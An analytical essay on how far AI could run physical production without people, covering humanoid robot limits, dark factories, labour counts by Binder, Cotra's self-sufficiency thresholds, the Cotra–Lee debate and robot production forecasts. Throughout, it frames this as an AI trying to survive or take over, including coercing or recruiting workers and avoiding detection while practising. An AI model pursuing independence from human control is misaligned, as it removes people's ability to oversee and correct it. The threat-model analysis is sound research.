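Even with perfect software, a humanoid robot has to stop working to cool down. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, used to carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it overheated, and then needed 30 to 60 minutes to cool. Unitree has since improved it. In July 2026 Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Understanding AI, said the G1 could work for five to 15 minutes and then had to stop for ten. It can therefore work between a third and 60% of the time, not counting time spent charging.

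Unitree builds its robots to be cheap, so other humanoids may do better. The AI Index reports that AGIBOT runs about 100 humanoids under human control for up to 17 hours a day. A Figure 02 robot loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant over 11 months. It ran for about 1,250 hours in that time, an average of less than four hours a day.

Short battery life limits almost every robot that walks, flies or swims. According to Rivière and Denain, the best quadrupeds run for about two hours, as do most long-endurance drones and underwater robots. Wheeled robots can run for 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. Spare batteries help, and UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own, so short battery life mostly makes continuous work more expensive rather than impossible.

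Wear is harder to plan for because some faults appear only after long use. Agility Robotics found that a few of its humanoids had begun to fall over whenever they crouched. Over thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had bent until crouching pulled a cable loose, and standing up pushed it back in. A short demonstration would not have revealed this fault. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years.

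A legged robot that fails in this way can injure someone or break what it is carrying, so Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people. An AI that didn't care about injuries could skip the enclosures, but it would still lose the robots that failed and would need something with hands to find the loose cable.

Some robots can keep moving in harsh conditions or after damage. Rivière and Denain describe a Unitree humanoid that walked for hours in snow at −47°C, and a Skild AI controller that adapts when a motor jams or a limb breaks off. Such a controller helps a damaged robot keep moving but doesn't repair it.

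### Does a robot need hands like ours?

Robot hands have very little sense of touch. When Holson set his first challenges, he noted that the usual training methods lacked force feedback at the wrist, fine control of individual fingers, and any sense of touch. He guessed from videos that robots were precise to within 1 to 3 cm. Folding a towel doesn't require the missing abilities, which is partly why so many companies had shown robots folding laundry.

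Brooks thinks today's humanoids will never become dexterous because they are trained without touch data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which let a person feel at once when a screw has caught its thread or a glass is starting to slip. Most developers train robots mainly on camera images and joint positions, which don't capture this information. If Brooks is right, more recordings of the same kind won't help much.

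The main reply is that production doesn't require hands as good as ours. Human operators already do a wide range of tasks through crude grippers that give them little or no sense of touch, so the grippers must be physically capable of those tasks. People with numbed fingertips are clumsy but can still lift a full glass. Some people who have lost an arm use a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable, to farm and weld.

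Factories can also avoid the need for a robotic hand. An engineer can bolt a welding torch to a robot's wrist so that the robot doesn't have to grip it. An automatic screwdriver can detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning. If a part is hard to pick out of a bin, a conveyor can deliver it in the same position every time. One exception is the wiring harness, the bundle of cables in a car. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires, but people still do most of the laying out, because loose cables bend unpredictably.

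Physical Intelligence's results support both sides. Its robot turned a key in a lock with a simple gripper, which Holson had considered extremely difficult without force sensing. But the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange, so the robot could not have won those two medals with better software alone. A metal tool solved the orange problem, which is consistent with the reply to Brooks, and the company expects a narrower gripper to solve the sleeve problem. The examples of people with hooks and numb fingers show what the hardware allows, but they are weaker evidence that an AI will soon be able to do the same, because those people have human judgement and years of practice.

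The reply is convincing for a new factory with every station designed around robots, but much less so for work in places built for people, such as repairs inside an old power plant, where a robot has to reach whatever has broken. Most factories that an AI could take over today are also full of workstations laid out for human hands. Someone would have to rebuild those stations before cruder grippers would be good enough.

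## The work that still needs people

Some factories already run for hours or even weeks with almost nobody inside. People in the trade call them "dark" or "lights-out" factories because robots can work without lighting. They are the closest thing yet to a factory that an AI could run alone, but people still set up and repair the machines, and many more supply the parts, power and materials.

### Inside a dark factory

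Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing's Changping district is one of the best-documented near-fully automated factories. It cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $343 million) and has 11 production lines that run around the clock. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) describes a phone's route through the plant. Machines place tiny components on circuit boards, and robot arms carry up to 40 boards at a time to the testing equipment. Another robot adds steel plates and cushioning. Later machines attach the back cover, check that water can't get in, and test the antenna, camera and screen. Software adjusts the equipment using readings from tens of thousands of sensors. For example, it changes the pump pressure if a change in the weather thickens the glue.

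Workers at Xiaomi's phone factory load components into the machines that fill the circuit boards, and they move finished phones to the packing equipment. They also supervise and maintain the plant, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. The article gives Xiaomi's figure of 81% automation for the whole line, but it isn't clear whether that is a share of steps, machines or hours of work. TechSpot reported that a video Xiaomi's founder posted in 2024 shows a handful of people monitoring the plant from what he calls the War Room.

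Companies like to boast about these plants, so their figures need careful reading. Xiaomi once advertised that its plant made a phone every second, but now says it makes one every six seconds. The plant's stated capacity of 10 million phones a year would require one about every three seconds.

The Japanese company FANUC matters more to an AI trying to build machines, because its factories make robots, motors and machine tools. *Direct input and output system* describes a FANUC production system that runs unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days. The system depends on automatic material handling as well as robots. In *Introduction of Factories*, FANUC claims only that its machining plants can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. At FANUC, robots do every step of making servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. In other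 FANUC plants, workers still assemble heavy parts with help from robots.

A dark factory can run unattended for a time but still needs people to visit. The trade publication Industrial Automation India repeats the 30-day figure, and it lists preventive maintenance, programming and supervision as human work.

### What people do on those visits

Robots can take over loading when the parts are large and arrive in known positions. At a machine-tool plant in Shenyang, a worker used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand. 武 and 洪 (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, report that carriers and robot arms now do this through the night, and that efficiency has risen by 50%. (The plant's AI also raises an alarm if it detects anyone smoking, so people evidently still go in.)

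Switching a machine from one product to another may require new tools, clamps and programs. Some companies schedule work around these changeovers. According to Seisanzai Japan, at a plant owned by Okuma, a Japanese maker of machine tools, operators make small batches during the day and robots make medium-sized batches at night. FANUC has automated part of the changeover. It reports that in the machining factory it opened in 2024, machines swap the jaws that grip the metal and top up the cutting fluid.

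Inspection and routine cleaning are moving to machines too. Hsu's *Made in America* (2026) reports that GE Appliances uses trained cameras to detect errors on its assembly lines in Georgia. At FANUC's sheet-metal plant, devices clean the dies, the shaped tools that bend the metal. But FANUC still describes its aim there as "minimal staff" rather than an empty building.

Repair is harder to automate. At Xiaomi's air-conditioner plant in Wuhan, the moulding and sheet-metal shops run without human intervention "under normal conditions", according to All About Industries, but those conditions don't include a broken machine. Installation is also hard to automate, because somebody has to bolt down, wire and align each new machine, and the job differs from one site to the next.

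The engineer Eric Drexler doesn't think these leftover jobs matter much. In *Toward deep automation*, he says that simple, specialised machines already make most of the movements in a factory, and people do the jobs that remain. He imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A chain of 1,000 single-motion devices could match the output of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device also cost a hundredth as much as a robot and worked ten times as fast, the chain would produce 1,000 times as much per dollar. He considers assembling unique equipment for a production line among the hardest jobs to automate, but also among the least important, because it is so rarely needed.

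Drexler is probably right about costs. A manufacturer can pay a few technicians to do the rare jobs at little expense. But an AI with no people to call on would have to do even those jobs itself or lose the production line.

Some of the remaining workers now do their jobs from outside the plant. At an iron-ore plant owned by the Chinese steelmaker Ansteel, robots sweep and inspect around the mills while the staff run everything from a control centre two kilometres away. A software-only AI with the right access and enough skill could replace these staff because they already work remotely, but it couldn't replace whoever drives to the plant when a mill jams.

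### Following the supply chain outwards

A factory with no staff would still need deliveries from suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. An AI trying to survive without people would have to keep enough of this supply chain running to replace its hardware.

Chips are probably the hardest part. According to AI Impacts, the processors that run AI last about five to seven years, so an AI would have to replace roughly 14 to 20% of them each year just to keep the same number running. Only a few companies can do each step in making the most advanced chips, and the steps take place in different parts of the world.

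An AI might be able to use worse chips. Today's supply chain is built to make chips cheaply in huge numbers, and a simpler one might be enough for an AI that only needed some chips. For example, electron beams can draw very fine circuits with much simpler equipment than the best light-based machines. They are far too slow for ordinary mass production, but an AI could in principle make up for this by building a great many electron-beam machines.

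Electricity is the more urgent problem, since an unattended grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Operators can run much of a power system remotely from control rooms, but crews have to go out when a storm brings down a line or a transformer burns out. A small AI might avoid the grid. A few solar panels could power a few chips and a pair of robots, which could scavenge more panels and chips from abandoned buildings. This would require robots much better at repairs than today's, and the AI would start with a tiny fraction of the computing power AI companies now use.

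Mining and transport are also partly automated but still depend on people. Driverless trucks haul ore, and automated cranes stack containers in ports. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten American cities, but the company has to map each new city first. People still repair the vehicles and usually load and unload them.

### Binder's count of the work

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed attempt to count this work. He asked what labour an economy would need if it existed mainly to build more of itself, and how much of that labour takes a body. He worked it out in four steps:

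1. He started from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest full set covers 402 industries in 2017, as Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.
2. He calculated the mix of industries in an economy that used the same methods as today but replaced human workers with robots and chips. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate it. Consumer goods and most services almost vanish, so it doesn't matter whether a robot can wait at tables or look after a baby.
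3. He listed the occupations in those industries and broke them down into activities with O*NET, an American database of what people do in each job. He weighted each activity by the number of people who do it.
4. He sorted the activities into five groups according to what it would take to automate them.

More than half of the work was either unnecessary or something a remote worker could do, and another 33% was manual. Binder divided the manual work into factory work (50%), outdoor or construction work (32%), and maintenance and repair (18%).

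| Kind of work | Share of all the labour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | More than half | Keeping records, coordinating a plant |
| Operating a machine | 6% | Driving a truck or a crane |
| Perception | 8% | Reading an instrument, measuring a part |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% | Fitting components together |
| Manual field work | About 11% | Laying pipes, bolting steel frames |
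| Manual maintenance and repair | About 6% | Replacing a failed part inside a machine |

Binder thinks an AI that could do all remote work could also take over machine operation and perception, given some extra sensors. He expects factory work to be the easiest manual work to automate, because engineers can design the building around the robots. Field work requires less precision but is less predictable. Repair is the hardest, since every breakdown is different and the broken part may be in a cramped space.

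The percentages are less precise than they look, because somebody had to decide which group each activity belongs in. The weights also reflect how many people do an activity, not how long they spend on it, so a mechanic's ten minutes of paperwork could count as much as an hour of repairs. If manual activities tend to take up more of the working day than other activities, 33% is too low. The three classes of manual work are rougher still, because Binder assigned each occupation to a single class, even though factory workers do some repairs and maintenance workers do a lot of routine servicing.

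Binder's view of what machines could do is also partly a guess. For construction, he relied on a general impression that the tasks are heavy and simple enough for machines, rather than grading them one by one. He guesses that if everything had to be automated today, with an AI as capable as a person but no new robot technology, a few percent of tasks couldn't be. These would mostly involve floppy materials or parts that a worker has to find by touch.

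*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) gives a similar ranking using a different method. It scores 19,000 O*NET tasks on how open they are to automation by AI, taking account of how much data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least. The two studies share a database, so they aren't fully independent, but both suggest that the last people working in a nearly automated economy would be repairing and building things.

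New equipment could reduce the need for people. A factory can build and test a whole power room and ship it as one unit, which leaves much less to install on site. A robot can replace a failed module even if it couldn't repair it in place. Engineers can add guide pins so that parts line up by themselves. None of this helps much with existing power stations and refineries.

Even a few tasks that still needed people would stop an economy with no willing workers, though they would hardly slow one that had them. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks.

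An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that such an explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The count of tasks is also little help in judging that likelihood, because it starts by assuming an AI that can do any remote job.

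### What self-sufficient AI would require

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a test for when machines no longer need people. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, starting with whatever chips, factories, power stations and robots it had at the time. At first it might make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make new chips and build somewhere to put them.

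The test depends on what people have built and handed over to AI, as well as on what AI could do in principle. An AI might be capable of running a power station with robots, but if people still ran every station, it could be unable to take over when they died. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between capability and use to last. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers will automate their own work as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit will delay them by more than a couple of years.

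Cotra has also described three thresholds that any sector could cross on the way to doing without people. Here they are for AI production, by which she means everything that goes into making and running AI systems, from chip plants and their equipment to power stations:

| Threshold | What would happen to AI production if all the people left |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | It would collapse to a very low level, but not to zero |
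| Parity | It would suffer less than if the AI systems left instead |
| Supremacy | It would go up, because people had been getting in the way |

No major sector has reached even adequacy in physical production. Cotra gives the example of farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and harvesters. But if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and yields would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because most of the yield depends on having both people and machines.

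A highly automated industry can still depend completely on people. If a product needs 100 steps and machines do 99 of them, a company might employ very few workers, but it would make nothing without them. The share of automated steps can rise for decades, and production would still stop if the workers left. If machines then become able to do the last step, the dependence can end suddenly.

Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency but may fall slightly short of it. Machines that could make chips without human help, but only enough to replace 5% of the stock each year, would have reached adequacy. With chips that last five to seven years, the AI population would still shrink unless better software made up the difference.

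### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and that it might take only five. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% even within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They set out their reasons in an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

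Lee's pessimism comes largely from having written about robots for years. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. He expects humanoids to spread more slowly. Once somebody has a prototype that can do everything a person can, he thinks it will take another 10 to 20 years to reach hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired robots.

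Lunch delivery may be a poor guide to chipmaking, though, because its margins are thin and its robots share the pavement with the public. AI companies badly need chips and can keep their robots inside factories, away from the public.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoids aren't very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra mostly blames their software, and she explains the slow progress of self-driving cars the same way. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, above all the hands. In the butter and shirt-folding tests, people controlled the same robots much better than models did, which supports Cotra's view. But the tests show little about whether those robots could splice a cable in a crawl space, even with a person controlling them.

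Lee conceded that robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, though people might have to redesign the world's machines "to have bigger knobs or something".

Lee's case depends more on repair. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He argues that businesses won't buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor, and will instead buy a simpler machine that does 90% of the job and pay somebody to carry the parts to it.

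This seems right about businesses, but an AI trying to survive would have a different standard. Suppose a robot works for *W* hours between breakdowns and each breakdown takes another robot *H* hours to fix. The robots spend a share *H*/*W* of their working time repairing each other. If a repair takes ten hours, that is 10% of their time when they break down every 100 hours, which would be tolerable, and all of their time when they break down every ten hours. Making the spare parts would take further work. So fragile robots could sustain themselves if they could do the repairs, but at present people do nearly all of them.

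Profit still matters because it determines how many robots exist. If repair costs keep businesses from buying humanoids, an AI will have few robots to use, however clever it is.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might take decades to get the chip plants running again. Much of what the workers know is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

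Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra adds that an AI might become good enough at learning that it wouldn't need this training. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that the profits would be so large. He guessed that chip plants had already automated most of their routine work and kept people on to fix problems, so replacing them would save their salaries but might not make the plant much faster. Cotra answered that the larger profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can supply, and new plants elsewhere struggle to find trained staff. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but thought the shortage of know-how might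 be what makes them hard to build.

It matters a lot whether an AI gains experience in chip plants before it takes over. An AI that had run the plants alongside their engineers for five years would have records of thousands of faults and what fixed them. One that took over suddenly would be in much the same position as the strangers in Lee's example, except that it could work faster and share what it learned between copies. It would also have to learn before its existing chips wore out.

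AI Impacts adds that an AI couldn't be confident of its skills without testing them, and that people would notice an AI practising chipmaking much more easily than one lying about its goals. A commenter objected that AI Impacts hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so had missed obvious ways to make it easier. The need for practice also gives less warning if companies are paying AI to practise, because nobody would be alarmed by an AI learning to run a chip plant at the owner's request.

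### The last one percent, everywhere

Even if robots could do 99% of the work in every industry, Lee thinks the remaining 1% would be spread over the whole planet, so the people needed to do it couldn't all work in one town. If an essential mineral comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the robots can't. The same goes for logging and for climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable.

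The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that companies have a strong reason to automate chip plants, but much less reason to automate the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods. Then large language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers had trained them on almost everything. Cotra expects robots to develop the same way, so that they can attempt unfamiliar jobs without a company having to train them for each one.

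Language models had the internet to learn from, and there is no equivalent store of data on physical skills such as how hard to turn a rusty valve. But if Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, the thousands of scattered jobs Lee describes would not each need a separate solution.

Lee treats humanoids as the best early sign of which way things are going. If robots improve but few of them are humanoids, he will conclude that people are keeping the last few percent of each job. He will take rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as evidence that he was wrong. Few humanoids replace a worker yet, so the rapid growth in shipments supports Cotra less than it seems to. For Cotra, any kind of machine would count, as long as automation keeps taking over more of the work behind AI.

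### People with earpieces

An AI without robot hands could direct human workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces so that it could see what they saw and tell them what to do next. They would need very little training, because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

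Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage of rapid industrial growth. This stage could come before capable robots because it needs only better software. An AI could coach individual workers, use recordings of their work to improve whole factories, and coordinate thousands of people on one project, changing the plan as they worked.

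Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies three factors:

| Source of the gain | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Each worker becomes more productive | About 2 times |
| Organisations become better run | About 3 times |
| More people do manual work, having lost desk jobs to AI | About 2 times |
| Combined | About 10 times |

The first factor comes from studies of workers in the same firm, where the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from comparing firms, where the top ones are about three times as productive as the average. Forethought rounds up in places, partly because AI might raise people above the level of today's best workers.

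Tenfold is probably too high, at least for the first few years. Some of the top firms are presumably at the top because they employ the best workers or own the best machines, so multiplying the first two factors counts part of the gain twice. Doubling the number of manual workers also won't double output unless they have machines to use and materials to work on. Instructions through an earpiece can't make a furnace melt steel ten times as fast. But even a doubling would be an enormous change, and it wouldn't require any new robots.

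Cotra and Lee disagree most sharply over how few people an AI would need. Cotra suggested a milestone at which about a thousand people doing unskilled work would be enough to sustain an AI population. She pictured millions of robots, with people doing only the few remaining tasks, like the worker in a nearly automated factory who picks things up and puts them down. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, though he later said he didn't know whether the answer was millions or hundreds of millions.

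Cotra and Lee disagree less about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't dispute it. They disagree about how far that number could fall before it reaches zero.

Lee's point about scattered work matters because a few people at each of many sites add up to a large workforce. As an invented example, suppose a stripped-down economy needed 10,000 sites, including mines, power stations, ports and factories, each with two people on hand at all times. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour weeks each post takes about 4.2 people, or roughly 84,000 in total, even though robots do almost everything. With 100,000 sites, the total would be 840,000. To get by with a few thousand people, an AI would need far fewer sites, people who travelled between them, or robots good enough that most sites could go without anyone for months.

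Nobody seems to have done this calculation with real data. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole chain behind AI, recording what people and machines do at each step, and to track how many people the chain could lose without the AI noticing. She thinks the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters because an AI could coerce or recruit a thousand much more easily.

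## How fast factories could build more robots

An AI that needed more robots than exist today could wait for people to build them. Denain and Rivière estimated how fast factories could do this if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted every robot made. If this happened at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

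They assume that money is no obstacle and that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. They mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, and they don't model a superintelligent AI directing the work. Either could speed up growth.

### Growth today

Denain and Rivière measured how quickly yearly production of each type of robot doubled between 2022 and 2025. The last column converts their doubling times into growth per year.

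| Type | Doubling time of yearly production | Yearly production multiplies each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 4 |
| Quadrupeds | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Drones | 33 months | 1.3 |
| Wheeled robots | 42 months | 1.2 |
| Robotic arms | 98 months (about 8 years) | 1.1 |

Humanoid production is growing the fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. Factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and demand for those uses is limited. If humanoids become useful, a different and far larger group of buyers will drive production, so past sales to universities are a poor guide to how fast it would grow.

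The trend is still some evidence that robot production could grow quickly. Humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, and makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines. Growth can also speed up in older industries. Factories were already making tens of thousands of robotic arms a year in the 1990s, and after a long plateau, growth picked up again in the 2010s when China expanded its manufacturing.

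So far, 2026 has followed the trend closely. Doubling every six months from the 2025 figure implies about 21,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, a little below what Counterpoint and IDC counted. Counterpoint's count was nearly four times its figure for a year earlier, according to 杨, and IDC's was up 432%, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, as Tao and Zhang (2026) reported in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. Because the counts differ so much, a growth rate is meaningful only if the same organisation counted in both years.

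Growth may have slowed since June. AGIBOT, the largest maker, built its 10,000th humanoid at the end of March and had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) and Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). That is about 10,000 in six months, hardly more than the 9,700 it shipped in the first half of the year. Unitree's third-quarter revenue rose 70% from a year earlier, which is fast but well short of fourfold. But that revenue includes quadrupeds, and if Unitree sold cheaper models, the number of robots sold could have grown faster than revenue.

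If every trend continued until 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, or one for every 27 manual workers, up from one for every 20,000. Denain and Rivière consider this projection much more speculative than theirs for other types of robots.

### What happened in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see what a sudden rise in demand might do to production. They compared the factor by which production grew each year before and after the shock, and calculated the acceleration by dividing the later factor by the earlier one.

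| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Drones flown by onboard camera, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

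They conclude that a shock speeds up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Planes, tanks and shells fall in that range. Rubber is far above it, but the United States started from almost nothing, and even with huge government spending it took four years to build the industry. Drones are below it because the figure covers the whole world, not just Ukraine.

The acceleration applies to yearly growth, so a doubling time of *T* months first has to be converted to a yearly multiplier, 2^(12/*T*). For quadrupeds, *T* is 10 and the multiplier is 2.3. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2, a doubling about every seven months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1, a doubling about every five months. Denain and Rivière round this to five to eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they get 10 to 16 months.

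This method projects the largest increases for products that were already growing fast. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 a year. Three years of accelerated growth from there gives 10 to 30 million a year. But to reach the top of that range, production would have to multiply by about 5.5 each year, and nothing in the table, including rubber, grew that fast.

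War may also be a poor comparison, because a wartime government can order a car company to make tanks and robot buyers can't. On the other hand, a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any of these products, so companies would have more money to spend and a stronger reason to fix shortages. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

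### Building the factories

Besides putting up the building, a company opening a factory has to install precision equipment, check that it works, develop the production process and train the staff. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were no object, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more.

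Western companies can save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and began converting the line to build its humanoid robot, Optimus, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). By late October, less than six months later, most of the new line was in place and early production had begun, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it would take at least another year to reach the planned 20,000 robots a week, because parts of the design are still changing. A conversion time of 6 to 10 months is therefore the time until a plant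 can start production, and a new kind of product may take much longer to reach full production.

Denain and Rivière based their estimate of the factory space needed to build humanoid robots on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics aims to build 10,000 robots a year. They assumed the plant would reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, which is close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a typical car plant. At that density, building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

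RoboFab is a weak basis for this estimate because it has never run near that rate. Denain and Rivière put its output at 150 to 500 robots a year, so it would have to make at least 12 times as many to reach the reduced figure. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. The comparison with cars gives the estimate better support, since a humanoid is much smaller than a car.

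Finding workers shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Denain and Rivière estimate that the 20 plants would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. If the plants used as many people per square foot as Agility plans for RoboFab, they would need nearly 800,000, but that is about a quarter of one percent of the world's manufacturing workforce. An AI that relied on these factories would need those people to keep working, and it couldn't hide 20 plants of that size.

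### The shortage of precision gears

Factories can already get most robot parts in huge quantities. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The part most likely to run out is the precision reducer, a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint.

An electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque. A reducer is a set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1, the motor turns 50 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets nearly 50 times the torque. This lets a small motor lift a heavy leg. The gears have to fit together to within micrometres, because any looseness at the hip becomes a much larger error at the foot.

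Humanoids typically have 20 to 40 reducers of three main types. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each type by the number in a fairly basic humanoid:

| Type of reducer | Typical place in a humanoid | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids this allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
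| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | about 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

A humanoid needs planetary and cycloidal gearboxes, so the limit is 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times production in 2025. If production kept doubling every six months, it would pass that limit in 2028.

The real limit is lower because other machines use reducers too. Denain and Rivière's figures imply four planetary reducers per quadruped. On current trends, they expect world production to reach about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year by the end of 2027. These robots would need 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, slightly more than the world makes now, so suppliers will have to expand even without a sudden jump in demand.

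The limit also depends heavily on the robot's design. Interesting Engineering gives a much higher number of reducers per humanoid, with 20 to 40 strain wave reducers and about as many planetary ones. If each robot needed 20 planetary reducers, today's output would be enough for only 150,000 humanoids. Tesla's current Optimus has dexterous hands with roughly 50 actuators each, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if much of the industry copied that design. The robots that companies could make fastest would have simple grippers, which are good enough for warehouse work but may not be for repairing a power station.

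Suppliers can expand fairly quickly, since making reducers is far easier than making chips and doesn't require a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock. With a shock, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Japanese companies have long dominated the market. According to Interesting Engineering, Harmonic Drive Systems still makes 80 to 85% of strain wave reducers, but its Chinese rival Leaderdrive has reached about 10% within a few years and is investing in capacity for another million a year. At 12 reducers per humanoid, that would supply only about 80,000 more humanoids a year.

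At higher volumes, other parts would also run short. Factories now make enough high-resolution encoders (which measure how far a joint has turned) and torque sensors for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. These estimates are probably too low, because many manufacturers don't publish their output, but making 10 million humanoids a year would still require expanding several supply chains at once.

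Strong motors also need rare-earth magnets, and China has about 90% of the world's capacity to process rare earths. Interesting Engineering calls this arguably the most acute chokepoint. The Chinese government could therefore slow robot production in other countries, whether people or an AI ran the factories.

### If demand jumped at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière considered factories and parts together to estimate how many robots a year the world could be making at the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

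| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

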